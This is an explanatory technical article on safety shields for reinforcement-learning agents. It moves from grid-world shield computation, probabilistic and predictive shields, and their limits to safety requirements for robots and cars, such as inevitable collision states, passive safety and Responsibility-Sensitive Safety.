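# Shielding autonomous vehicles and robots: from grid-world guarantees to continuous, moving surroundings

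## What a shield is and how it is computed in a grid world

A shield is a program that runs alongside an autonomous agent, such as a delivery drone or a driverless car, and stops it from taking actions that could lead to harm. Engineers compute the shield from a model of how the agent and its surroundings can move and a safety requirement such as "never hit a building". The shield then checks each action the agent intends to take against the computed result, and blocks or replaces those that fail. The agent can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the computation doesn't depend on the agent's internal workings.

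The strongest results on shields come from grid worlds, small artificial maps in which everything occupies a cell and time passes in steps. There, a shield can come with a proof that the agent never breaks the requirement. Cars and robots move continuously, among people who do not take turns, and their sensors have delays and errors. How much of the proof still holds outside the grid depends on the assumptions it relies on.

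### A drone on a grid

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, explains shielding with a drone that has to deliver a package in a town represented as a grid. The drone is the agent, its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are north, east, south and west. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

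In reinforcement learning, the agent finds a policy by trial and error. It acts, observes the new state, receives a number called the reward (positive for a delivery, negative for a crash) and shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. This does not make the drone safe, because the agent will try unsafe actions while it learns, and its policy may still choose them in some states after training.

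In a wind from the southwest, a drone that flies north out of cell 4A reaches cell 4B with probability p and drifts into cell 5B, where there is a building, with probability 1 − p. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this uncertainty. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions and, for every state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s, a) over the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

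The MDP also includes rewards, but a shield does not need them. It can ignore the outside temperature, the delivery address and anything else that does not affect collisions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) studied the arcade game Pac-Man and service robots in a warehouse, and the part of the MDP needed for safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

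### The safety game

Proving that something never happens requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. We can therefore drop the probabilities and keep only the possible next states. This gives a safety game in which the agent picks an action, an opponent representing the surroundings picks one of the possible next states, and the agent loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. For example, when the drone picks north, the opponent may move it north or northeast. A drone that stays safe against the opponent's worst choices stays safe in every possible wind.

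The states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever the surroundings do, form the winning region. The way to find it is to work backwards from disaster:

1. Mark all unsafe states as dangerous.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the surroundings have some answer that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing. The states that remain are the winning region.

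Könighofer and colleagues draw a fragment of the town in which the available moves are north and east. Cell 4A joins the dangerous set in the first pass because either move can end in 5B. The second pass adds cells from which the surroundings can force a crash within two steps, and each later pass allows one more step. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) formally defines the set after i passes, which game theorists call an attractor, as the states from which the opponent can force a bad state in at most i steps. In a finite game, the set stops growing after finitely many passes because each pass either adds a state or ends the computation. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game graph.

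### A cart and a wall, by hand

The example of a cart rolling towards a wall is small enough to work through on paper. The cart's state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in cells and v is the speed in cells per step, up to a maximum of 4. In each step the cart can hold its speed, accelerate by 1, or brake, which lowers its speed by 1 but never below 0. It then moves forward by its new speed. The cart crashes if d is 0 or less.

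In state (1, 2), the cart is at distance 1 from the wall and moving at speed 2. If it brakes, its speed drops to 1, but it still moves one cell and hits the wall. If it holds its speed or accelerates, it hits the wall faster. Every action leads to a crash, so the first pass marks (1, 2) as dangerous.

From (3, 3), braking cuts the speed to 2 and leaves the cart at distance 1. This is not a crash, so the first pass does not mark (3, 3). But braking puts the cart in (1, 2), which the first pass marked as dangerous, and the other two actions crash at once. The second pass therefore marks (3, 3) as well, even though the cart is still three cells from the wall.

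At (2, 2), holding the speed causes a crash, but braking leads to (1, 1), and braking again stops the cart one cell short. The state is therefore in the winning region, and the shield permits only braking there.

| Speed | Distances marked in pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Shortest safe distance | Shortest distance at which the cart may hold its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | 1 | 1 |
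| 1 | none | none | none | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | none | none | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | none | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

A fourth pass adds nothing, so the computation stops. The result is the usual braking-distance rule: full braking from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, and the cart is safe exactly when its distance is larger than that. A formula would have been enough here, but the backward computation is useful when bends, other vehicles and several requirements together make the formula too hard to guess.

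### From the winning region to a shield

The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the agent inside the winning region, whatever the surroundings do next. An agent that starts inside the region always has at least one allowed action, and taking it keeps the agent inside, so by induction the agent never reaches an unsafe state. This proof gives a hard guarantee that the agent never violates the requirement as long as the model's assumptions hold.

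Designers can apply the rule before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield limits the agent's choices to safe actions, which leaves the cart only one at (2, 2). A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms now have such a version. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, but it can disrupt learning, because the agent may choose one action and receive the reward for another. Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed.

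Besides being safe, a shield should be permissive, meaning that it blocks no more actions than safety requires. A shield that braked the cart in every state would keep it off the wall but would be useless. In a safety game, a shield that blocks exactly the actions that could lead out of the winning region is both safe and as permissive as a safe shield can be.

Shielding began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses shields to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits too complex to verify as a whole. Its example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red before the green light switches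 from one road to the other. The shield must correct a wrong output in the same time step because it cannot halt or delay the circuit.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018). They also proved the permissiveness claim for their construction, showing that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action carries a nonzero chance of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards.

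One example is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. It holds 100 litres, the open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the full rate add 6 litres, possibly with no outflow, and the valve cannot close sooner. The 93-litre limit was computed from a game with 602 states and is not stated in the requirement.

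Their robot experiments were small too. On a 9×9 grid with walls and four bombs, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order and was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. On a 15×9 grid, it had to avoid a second agent that circled the centre. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Only unshielded learners collected negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. The paper also tests a "self-driving car" that drives around a block on a map of 480×480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step with only walls to avoid. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when the simulation ended. This is a sensible first test, but it includes no traffic, and for the two grids the shield had an exact model of the environment.

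The shield probably needs to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most experiments, the final policies from shielded training were less safe than those from unshielded training. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad action has little chance to learn that it is bad, and penalties for blocked actions did not solve this problem.

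### Allowing a small risk

Guaranteeing safety in the worst case can be too strict a requirement. Suppose the floor under the cart is sometimes slippery, so that a braking step may leave the speed unchanged. In the safety game, the surroundings control whether the brake grips, and in the worst case it never does. The backward computation then marks every state with a positive speed as losing, and the winning region contains only states in which the cart is parked. Könighofer and colleagues raise the same problem for sensors and motors, which fail only rarely. They note that a model without faults is too optimistic, while one in which the sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

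A probabilistic shield takes the probabilities into account. It has two settings, a horizon of h steps and a risk threshold ε. An action counts as safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon is at most ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The winning region now consists of the states that have at least one safe action.

The horizon h is needed because an event with a small chance at every step becomes almost certain given enough time. Without a horizon, the shield would be nearly as strict as the one from the safety game. A designer might set h to the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

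To compute the risks, write x(s, h) for the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is not unsafe and no steps remain. Otherwise

x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a)(s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and gives the risk of action a. The computation fills in the values for h = 1, then 2, and so on.

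Suppose the cart's brake slips in 5% of braking steps. At (1, 1) the cart has to brake, and it crashes with probability 0.05. At (2, 2) it needs two braking steps in a row without a slip, so its risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. At (4, 2) the cart can hold its speed or brake. Holding its speed leads to (2, 2) and carries the same risk of 0.0975, while braking carries a risk of about 0.005. A shield with ε = 0.05 and a horizon of at least four steps therefore blocks holding the speed and allows braking. The shield in the table allowed both because it was computed for a brake that never slips.

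With the same ε, no action passes the test at (2, 2). Jansen and colleagues, who introduced the probabilistic shield, avoided this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no larger than the smallest risk in that state, where δ is a chosen number between 0 and 1. The safest action is therefore always allowed, however dangerous it is.

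A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the chance of a violation stays below a stated bound as long as the model's assumptions hold. Limiting the risk of each action does not give this guarantee, because small risks add up over a run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can keep the total risk under a nonzero bound without interfering with some safe policies.

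### Two demonstrations

Könighofer and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on their delivery drone, using each as a pre-shield. The drone received a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each safety violation. In the first test, it also received a small penalty for every step.

In the first grid world, the model treats a second drone as an adversary trying to collide with the delivery drone, so the guarantee holds whatever the second drone does. Over five training runs, the shielded drone never violated the requirement, and it learned to deliver the package in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone needed. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it collided while learning. The shielded drone learned faster because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

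The second grid world has buildings and wind. Each cell has its own wind direction, and at every step there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone that way. The shields used a 20-step horizon, with the threshold ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds gave fewer violations. The drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone. They also earned more than the drone with a threshold of 0, which was allowed no risk.

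The learned routes show why. Without a shield, the drone took the shortest and narrowest path, close to the walls. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept a little further from them. With ε at 0, it went all the way round the building. These results show that a shield need not slow learning, and that requiring zero risk can force a detour even in a simple simulated town. Two maps cannot establish how large these effects are elsewhere, and the drones flew in worlds made of the same cells and steps as the shields' models.

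### What the guarantee takes for granted

A grid world meets several conditions simply by being a grid world, and the proof uses all of them.

The backward computation ends because a grid world has finitely many states. A real cart's distance can take infinitely many values, and researchers have extended shields to such continuous states, with heavier computations. Even in a finite model, the number of states grows quickly as carts are added. A cart with 100 possible distances and 5 speeds has 500 states, two such carts have 250,000, and three have 125 million. Könighofer and colleagues say shielding can currently handle billions of states and warn that real applications may need far more.

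Time is discrete, so the model represents the state of the world once per step and nothing in between. If two drones collide while swapping neighbouring cells during one step, the model never places them in the same cell. A requirement that forbids only shared cells therefore does not rule out this collision.

The shield's guarantee assumes that the model is correct, meaning that it leaves out nothing that can happen. The model may include things that cannot happen, which only makes the shield stricter. Alshiekh and colleagues build this assumption into the game by counting it as won as soon as the surroundings do something the model excludes. The proof covers nothing that happens after that. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that computes a shield and connects it to standard learning tools in a few lines of code. According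 to the paper, the user still has to supply the model, and building it can take considerable effort.

The method assumes that the shield receives the exact state without delay. Pranger and Könighofer require a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, which in a grid world can be as simple as reading off the coordinates. If the cart is at (3, 3) but its sensor reports distance 4, the shield looks up (4, 3), which the table lists as safe. It then allows braking, and the cart hits the wall. A reading that is one step old causes the same kind of error, because a cart holding speed 3 has since moved three cells. The method also makes an assumption about who moves first. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the surroundings move first and the agent responds, while in the survey's game the agent chooses first. A drone would be safe in more cells if it could sense each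 gust before choosing its action.

A shield has to give its answer before the agent must act. Looking up an action in a finished table is fast, but the time needed to fill the table grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. The Snake study instead computed risks during operation. A service robot, for instance, could do this while travelling down a corridor towards the next junction. The method has no upper limit on computation time, so the robot may reach the junction before the computation finishes. The robot can wait there until it does, but a car on a motorway can't stop to wait.

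Finally, a shield assumes that at least one action is safe. This is true everywhere inside the winning region, but the agent has to start there, and for some requirements the region is empty. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement where possible. The software of Pranger and Könighofer falls back on the actions with the smallest risk. This does not help the cart at (3, 3) with a reliable brake, because all three actions are certain to end in a crash. The rule therefore ranks them equally, although the cart would hit the wall at speed 1 if it braked and at speed 3 if it held its speed.

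## A recent grid-world result and the limits its authors state

When a post-shield rejects an action, it has to choose a replacement, and several actions may be safe. Pranger and Könighofer's software lets the user choose whether the replacement is a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action the agent rates highest. The first two options don't account for the agent's task, and the third relies on ratings the agent may have learned in different surroundings.

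In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) propose a shield that calculates which safe action will be best for the agent over the next few moves. The paper is a good example of what grid-world results establish, because they combine a safety proof with a small experiment and state what would have to change for a real robot.

### How the predictive shield works

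The method builds on Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the long-run reward for taking a in s. After a move that brings reward r and leads to state s′, it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the entry, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

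Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that also records each move and its result in a model of the world. Between real moves, it replays recorded ones and updates its Q-table from them, so it learns more from the same experience.

Dyna-Q adapts slowly when the world changes. If someone moves an obstacle, the agent keeps following the old route until many further moves have corrected its table. Jin and colleagues wanted an agent that could adapt to such a change at once, without retraining.

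Their shield needs a safety controller, which is a pre-shield whose list of allowed actions can change from one time step to the next. The list is empty in any state where the controller cannot keep the agent safe. At each time step, the predictive shield uses the controller as follows:

1. It simulates the agent's preferred actions, checking the next action and N further ones, where N is the prediction horizon. If every state that could result has a non-empty list, the agent acts as it intended.
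2. Otherwise, the shield copies the Q-values of all states within N + 1 steps into a temporary table.
3. It replays moves from nearby states, as Dyna-Q does, but first replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. The temporary table comes to reflect what each action is worth to an agent that has a shield.
4. The agent picks the action with the highest value in the temporary table, or occasionally a random one. The shield checks this choice too and replaces it if it is unsafe.

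The next time the shield has to intervene, it starts from a fresh copy of the original table. Jin and colleagues chose not to write the corrections into the original because a move that is unsafe now may be safe a few steps later. The occasional random action is meant to free an agent that has started going in circles, which can happen when the horizon is too short.

### Two changed layouts

Jin and colleagues ran their tests on 6×6 and 7×7 grids based on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small maps by Leike, Martic and colleagues for studying unsafe behaviour in learning agents. The agent knows its coordinates and can move up, down, left or right, or stop. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for a collision and 1 for every time step.

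The agent trained in one layout for up to 2,000 episodes and then had to find its way in a changed one. In the first world, a row of four new obstacles lay across the route it had learned. In the second, the learned route led through a gate that was always open during training but stayed closed until the third time step of the test.

Without a shield, the agent followed its old route and crashed in both worlds. The main baseline was a shield that replaces every unsafe action with a stop. The table shows path lengths relative to the shortest possible path, averaged over six starting cells in each world.

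| Method | Path length, new obstacles | Path length, gate | Seconds per step, new obstacles | Seconds per step, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q retrained in the changed layout | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.718 | 0.729 |
| Shield that only stops | never arrives | 1.000 | – | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | never arrives | 1.073 | – | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.150 | 0.936 |
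| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.764 | 0.965 |

In the first world, the stopping shield kept the agent safe, but the agent stayed stuck in front of the obstacles forever. With the predictive shield at horizon 0, the agent was still circling through the same few cells after 30 time steps. Presumably it stepped aside and then moved back because of the old Q-values. With horizon 1, it got around the obstacles on paths about 6% longer than the shortest. Jin and colleagues attribute the extra length to the random actions.

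The stopping shield performed best at the gate. It held the agent in place until the gate opened, and the agent then took the shortest path. With the predictive shield at horizon 1, the agent started on a detour, turned back when the gate opened, and still arrived four steps before the retrained agent, which took the long way round in 13 steps. But if the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the detour would be the better choice, and the stopping shield would still keep the agent waiting.

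The stopping shield would score perfectly in both worlds if only collisions were counted. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting both how often a robot collides and how often it resorts to fallback manoeuvres, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use. In the system it describes, stopping is the first of four fallbacks. The robot can also reverse to a state where it had safe options, search again among more candidate actions, or call a human operator.

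The stopping shield is also a rather weak baseline. Alshiekh and colleagues had already described a post-shield that receives several actions from the agent, ranked by preference. Jin and colleagues mention this design but did not test it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from prediction and how much from having an alternative to stopping.

### Too slow for a control loop

With horizons 1 and 2, the predictive shield took between 0.94 and 1.76 seconds per step. A mobile robot usually has far less time. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, runs its *Controller Server* at a default rate of 20 control cycles a second, or 50 milliseconds each. One decision by the shield would take 19 to 35 of these cycles. A car at 50 km/h covers 16 metres in the 1.15 seconds that the shield needed with horizon 1 in the first world.

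Much of this time is probably unrelated to prediction, because the stopping shield plans nothing and still took 0.75 seconds per step. A better program could therefore be much faster. But prediction also takes time. Extending the horizon from 1 to 2 added 0.61 seconds per step in the first world, on a grid with at most 49 cells.

Other safety filters come closer to the speed a robot needs. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports a filter for a robot arm that takes 49 milliseconds per step, just inside a 50-millisecond cycle. Recognising the objects in the camera image takes 19 milliseconds of that, and choosing the safe command takes 11. A slow filter can also work if a faster controller keeps the robot steady in the meantime. In *Shield-Loco* (2026), a four-legged robot's filter needed about 200 milliseconds to plan footholds with a horizon of 6 and about 400 with a horizon of 8, but a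 separate controller kept the robot upright by adjusting its legs 50 times a second.

A robot could split the work in Jin and colleagues' method in a similar way. The final safety check needs only the safety controller's list, so it could run in every cycle while a slower process searches for the best action.

### What the proof covers

The paper's theorem gives the usual hard guarantee of a shield for an agent that has a safety controller and starts in a state with a non-empty list. The guarantee depends only on the last check, not on prediction, so the stopping shield has it too, as would an agent that picked safe actions at random.

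Jin and colleagues assume that a safety controller is available and describe its design as outside the scope of the paper. This assumption is harmless for a 7×7 grid with fixed walls, where the backward computation from the unsafe states would produce a controller almost instantly, but building one is most of the difficulty for a car in traffic. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that the usual requirement of a known model is "seldom met in practice".

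They also point out that learning from a learned model, as Dyna-Q does, gives no formal safety guarantee. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping two models separate, so errors in the model that Dyna-Q learns can send the agent on a detour but cannot make it crash as long as the safety controller is correct.

The paper's claim about efficiency comes with more conditions. Jin and colleagues argue that the temporary table converges to the right values for a shielded agent, so that the agent can take the best safe route, if

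- the learned model is complete,
- the horizon is so long that looking one step further would reveal no new states,
- the world is static, and
- the learning rate, the number of replayed moves and similar settings are suitable.

The experiments do not meet these conditions. Opposite corners of an empty 6×6 grid are ten steps apart, so the horizon would have to be at least 10, but the longest one tested was 2. The gate world is also not static. The nearly shortest paths in the table are therefore an experimental finding about two layouts, and a larger dead end might well need a longer horizon than a row of four obstacles does.

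The gate is also an easy change to handle. When it opens, an unsafe move becomes safe, so a shield designed for a fixed layout is merely too cautious. A gate that closed on the agent would be much harder, because the safety controller would have to account for the closure a step in advance. The theorem still holds in that case, but only because it assumes a controller that can predict where the danger will be.

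### Moving obstacles and continuous space

Jin and colleagues say that their method does not ensure the best path among moving obstacles. The safety model would have to predict where each obstacle could go, and a hard guarantee would require an over-approximation, a set containing every position the obstacle might reach. On grids as small as theirs, such a set can cover more than half of the cells within three steps. They conclude that policies that are both safe and efficient are especially hard to find in highly dynamic surroundings.

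The usual way to handle continuous space is discretisation, which divides position, speed and other quantities into cells, but if the cells have to be fine, there may be too many to compute with. Jin and colleagues suggest refining the cells only where necessary, or learning directly in continuous space. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding, a method by Banerjee and colleagues, does the latter, but Jin and colleagues consider it unclear whether it would remain computationally feasible with long horizons and many dimensions, particularly when obstacles can move freely.

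### Grid tests in 2026

Researchers were still testing new shields on grids a year later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) used two maps, of 43×43 and 23×23 cells, from a simulated city called LogiCity. The agent has the same five actions as in Jin and colleagues' worlds. It knows its coordinates and whether it is school time, when pedestrians occupy cells on the shortest route. On the smaller map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action instead of taking the one it chose, which imitates inertia.

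Their shield assesses the safety of whole manoeuvres, called options. Each of the four options takes the agent to the next junction in one direction. A set of logical rules gives the probability that a single action is safe, and an option's safety is the expected product of these probabilities along the way. The agent learns to estimate an option's safety from experience, so it needs no model of how the city behaves. The shield then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1.

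Suppose the agent would choose a risky option with probability 0.8 and a safer one with probability 0.2, and their estimated safety values are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its safety value gives 0.08 and 0.18, so after rescaling, the agent still takes the risky option 31% of the time. This kind of shield makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

On the smaller map, the method reduced violations during training by 75% compared with a shield that judges single actions, and by 98% when the agent had learned the safety estimates beforehand. These figures are averages over ten training runs. But Ascari and colleagues assumed that the safety rules were correct and that the sensors, which report on the four neighbouring cells, were free of noise. They name CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, as the natural next step.

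Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, also comes with grid worlds. They extended MiniGrid, a popular library of such worlds, with slippery tiles and adversaries, and their program translates each world into the model the shield needs. In one demonstration, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside a lava field. The unshielded agent learned to collect a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents rarely did. In another, the agent must get past a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

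Because the translation is automatic, the model matches the grid world by construction. No such translation exists for a street, and Pranger and Könighofer leave a similar one for robot simulators to future work. The software also stores every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

### The case for grids

Leike and colleagues chose grids for their suite because they simplify the learning problem and leave few other factors that could explain a result. They also regard grids as a minimal safety check, since an algorithm that misbehaves on a tiny map is unlikely to behave safely in the real world.

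Their lava world is such a check, and it closely resembles Jin and colleagues' experiment. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the test map shifts the bridge by one cell. After a million training steps, two standard learning algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points on the test map, where reaching the goal is worth 50. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The 2026 paper *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* still evaluates agents on five worlds from the suite.

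We learn much less when an agent passes a gridworld test than when it fails one. Leike and colleagues warn that gridworlds leave out every problem that comes from the complexity of real tasks, and that a test suite can reveal problems but never prove there are none.

In small worlds, researchers can also calculate how safe a policy is instead of estimating it from crashes. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues studied shields that learn the transition probabilities while the agent trains in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their five worlds have between 202 and 2,000 states, so a model checker, a program that analyses all possible runs of a model, could compute the exact risk of every finished policy. They tried 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times, which would be expensive with a physical robot because crashes could break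 it.

One series of runs varied only the shield's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. In one world, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with higher rewards, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes with horizons of up to 75 steps, and in none with horizons of 100 steps or more. In a second world, where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, the effect was gradual. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

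Movement made the shield's task harder even in these small worlds. Of the five, only the collision-avoidance task has a moving opponent, another aircraft that changes altitude at random. The shield's model improved most slowly there. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the opponent, because learning how it moves takes more data than learning about static obstacles.

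## Stating the safety requirement for a vehicle or robot

In a grid world, the safety requirement is a list of cells that the agent must never enter. No shield can guarantee the obvious equivalent for a car, that it never collides with anything, because some collisions depend entirely on other people.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car with other cars on every side. If they steer into it, it can't avoid a crash. Cars end up in such positions on every highway with more than two lanes. A car required to avoid them would have to stay in the car park, where another driver could still hit it. In a safety game where other drivers may do anything physically possible, the winning region on a busy road is therefore empty, and a shield has no safe strategy to enforce.

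### States in which a collision is unavoidable

A robot can also be certain to crash well before it touches anything. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. The cart in the grid example was in such a state at (3, 3).

Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, works out the simplest continuous case. A robot moves along a line at speed *v* and can brake at up to *a*. It needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so if a fixed object is closer than that, a collision is unavoidable. If the object is approaching at speed *w*, the robot has to stop and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the object approaches, which requires an initial gap of (*v* + *w*)²/2*a*. At 10 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², the robot needs 10 metres for a fixed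 object and 22.5 metres for one approaching at 5 m/s.

To rule out such states, a robot must account for its own dynamics and for how other objects will move, and in general must look infinitely far ahead. Fraichard checked several working robots against these criteria, including the museum guides Rhino and Minerva, and each failed at least one. Rhino and Minerva treated every moving object as stationary. Yet the robots had operated in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures that the people avoided the robots.

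A robot that knew the future could avoid every inevitable collision state. Without that knowledge, it can allow for every movement an obstacle might make, but the area the obstacle might occupy then grows until no safe path is left. Fraichard therefore adopts the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing" and recommends weaker requirements that a robot can meet.

### Being at rest before any contact

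Passive safety requires that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) adopted it in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* for a robot that sees only part of its surroundings and doesn't know how the obstacles will move.

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². It stops in one second, after half a metre. A person approaching at no more than 2 m/s covers at most two metres in that second. If we ignore reaction time, the robot has to start braking while the person is at least 2.5 metres away. This calculation requires an upper bound on people's speed but no prediction of where they are going.

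This requirement also avoids an empty winning region, because a robot at rest satisfies it whatever the surroundings do. If everything that moves were passively safe, there would be no collisions.

The weakness is that the robot may stop anywhere, including directly in front of someone who can no longer avoid it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore distinguish four requirements:

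| Requirement | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Nothing, as it covers only stationary ones |
| Passive safety | It never collides while moving | A maximum speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves obstacles enough room to avoid a collision | A maximum speed, a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time |
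| Passive orientation safety | It avoids collisions in the directions it is responsible for, such as the front and sides | A maximum speed, and responsibility for collisions from other directions, such as behind |

Mitsch and colleagues proved all four with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Their models combine the robot's discrete decisions with its continuous motion, and the proofs hold for any values of the speed and braking limits. They also proved that robots obeying these rules can still reach a destination and get through intersections, so the rules don't achieve safety by keeping the robot from ever moving.

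Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016) proved passive safety in *SafeGuardPF* for a controller that needs only the robot's state relative to the nearest obstacle point. They also ran the controller on a real wheeled research robot, the Pioneer P3-AT.

Being at rest is a poor definition of safety for a car. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway is passively safe, even though the driver behind may be unable to avoid hitting it. Passive friendly safety would rule out such a stop, but it requires assumptions about the other driver's brakes and reactions.

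### Not causing a collision

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, requires that a car never cause a collision. It is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS starts from five rules:

1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
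2. Leave enough room when moving in front of others.
3. Don't force your way through just because you have priority.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

For the first rule, RSS calculates how much distance a car must keep from the one in front. In the worst case it considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is accelerating. The rear car takes some time to respond and then brakes more gently. The minimum distance is

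d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

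| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers during the response time at its present speed | 7.5 m |
| ½ a ρ² | Extra distance because it is accelerating | 0.4 m |
| (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b | Its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, 16.5 m/s | 34.0 m |
| − v_f² / 2B | The front car's braking distance, subtracted because the front car moves on while it brakes | −14.1 m |
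| d | Minimum distance | 27.8 m |

At 15 m/s, the rear car takes about 1.9 seconds to cover 27.8 metres, so in this case RSS requires nearly the same gap as the two-second rule.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the proper response defined in RSS. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. The gap is safe when the rear car sets off, and whenever it becomes unsafe, the response starts with just enough room to stop. The proof holds as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

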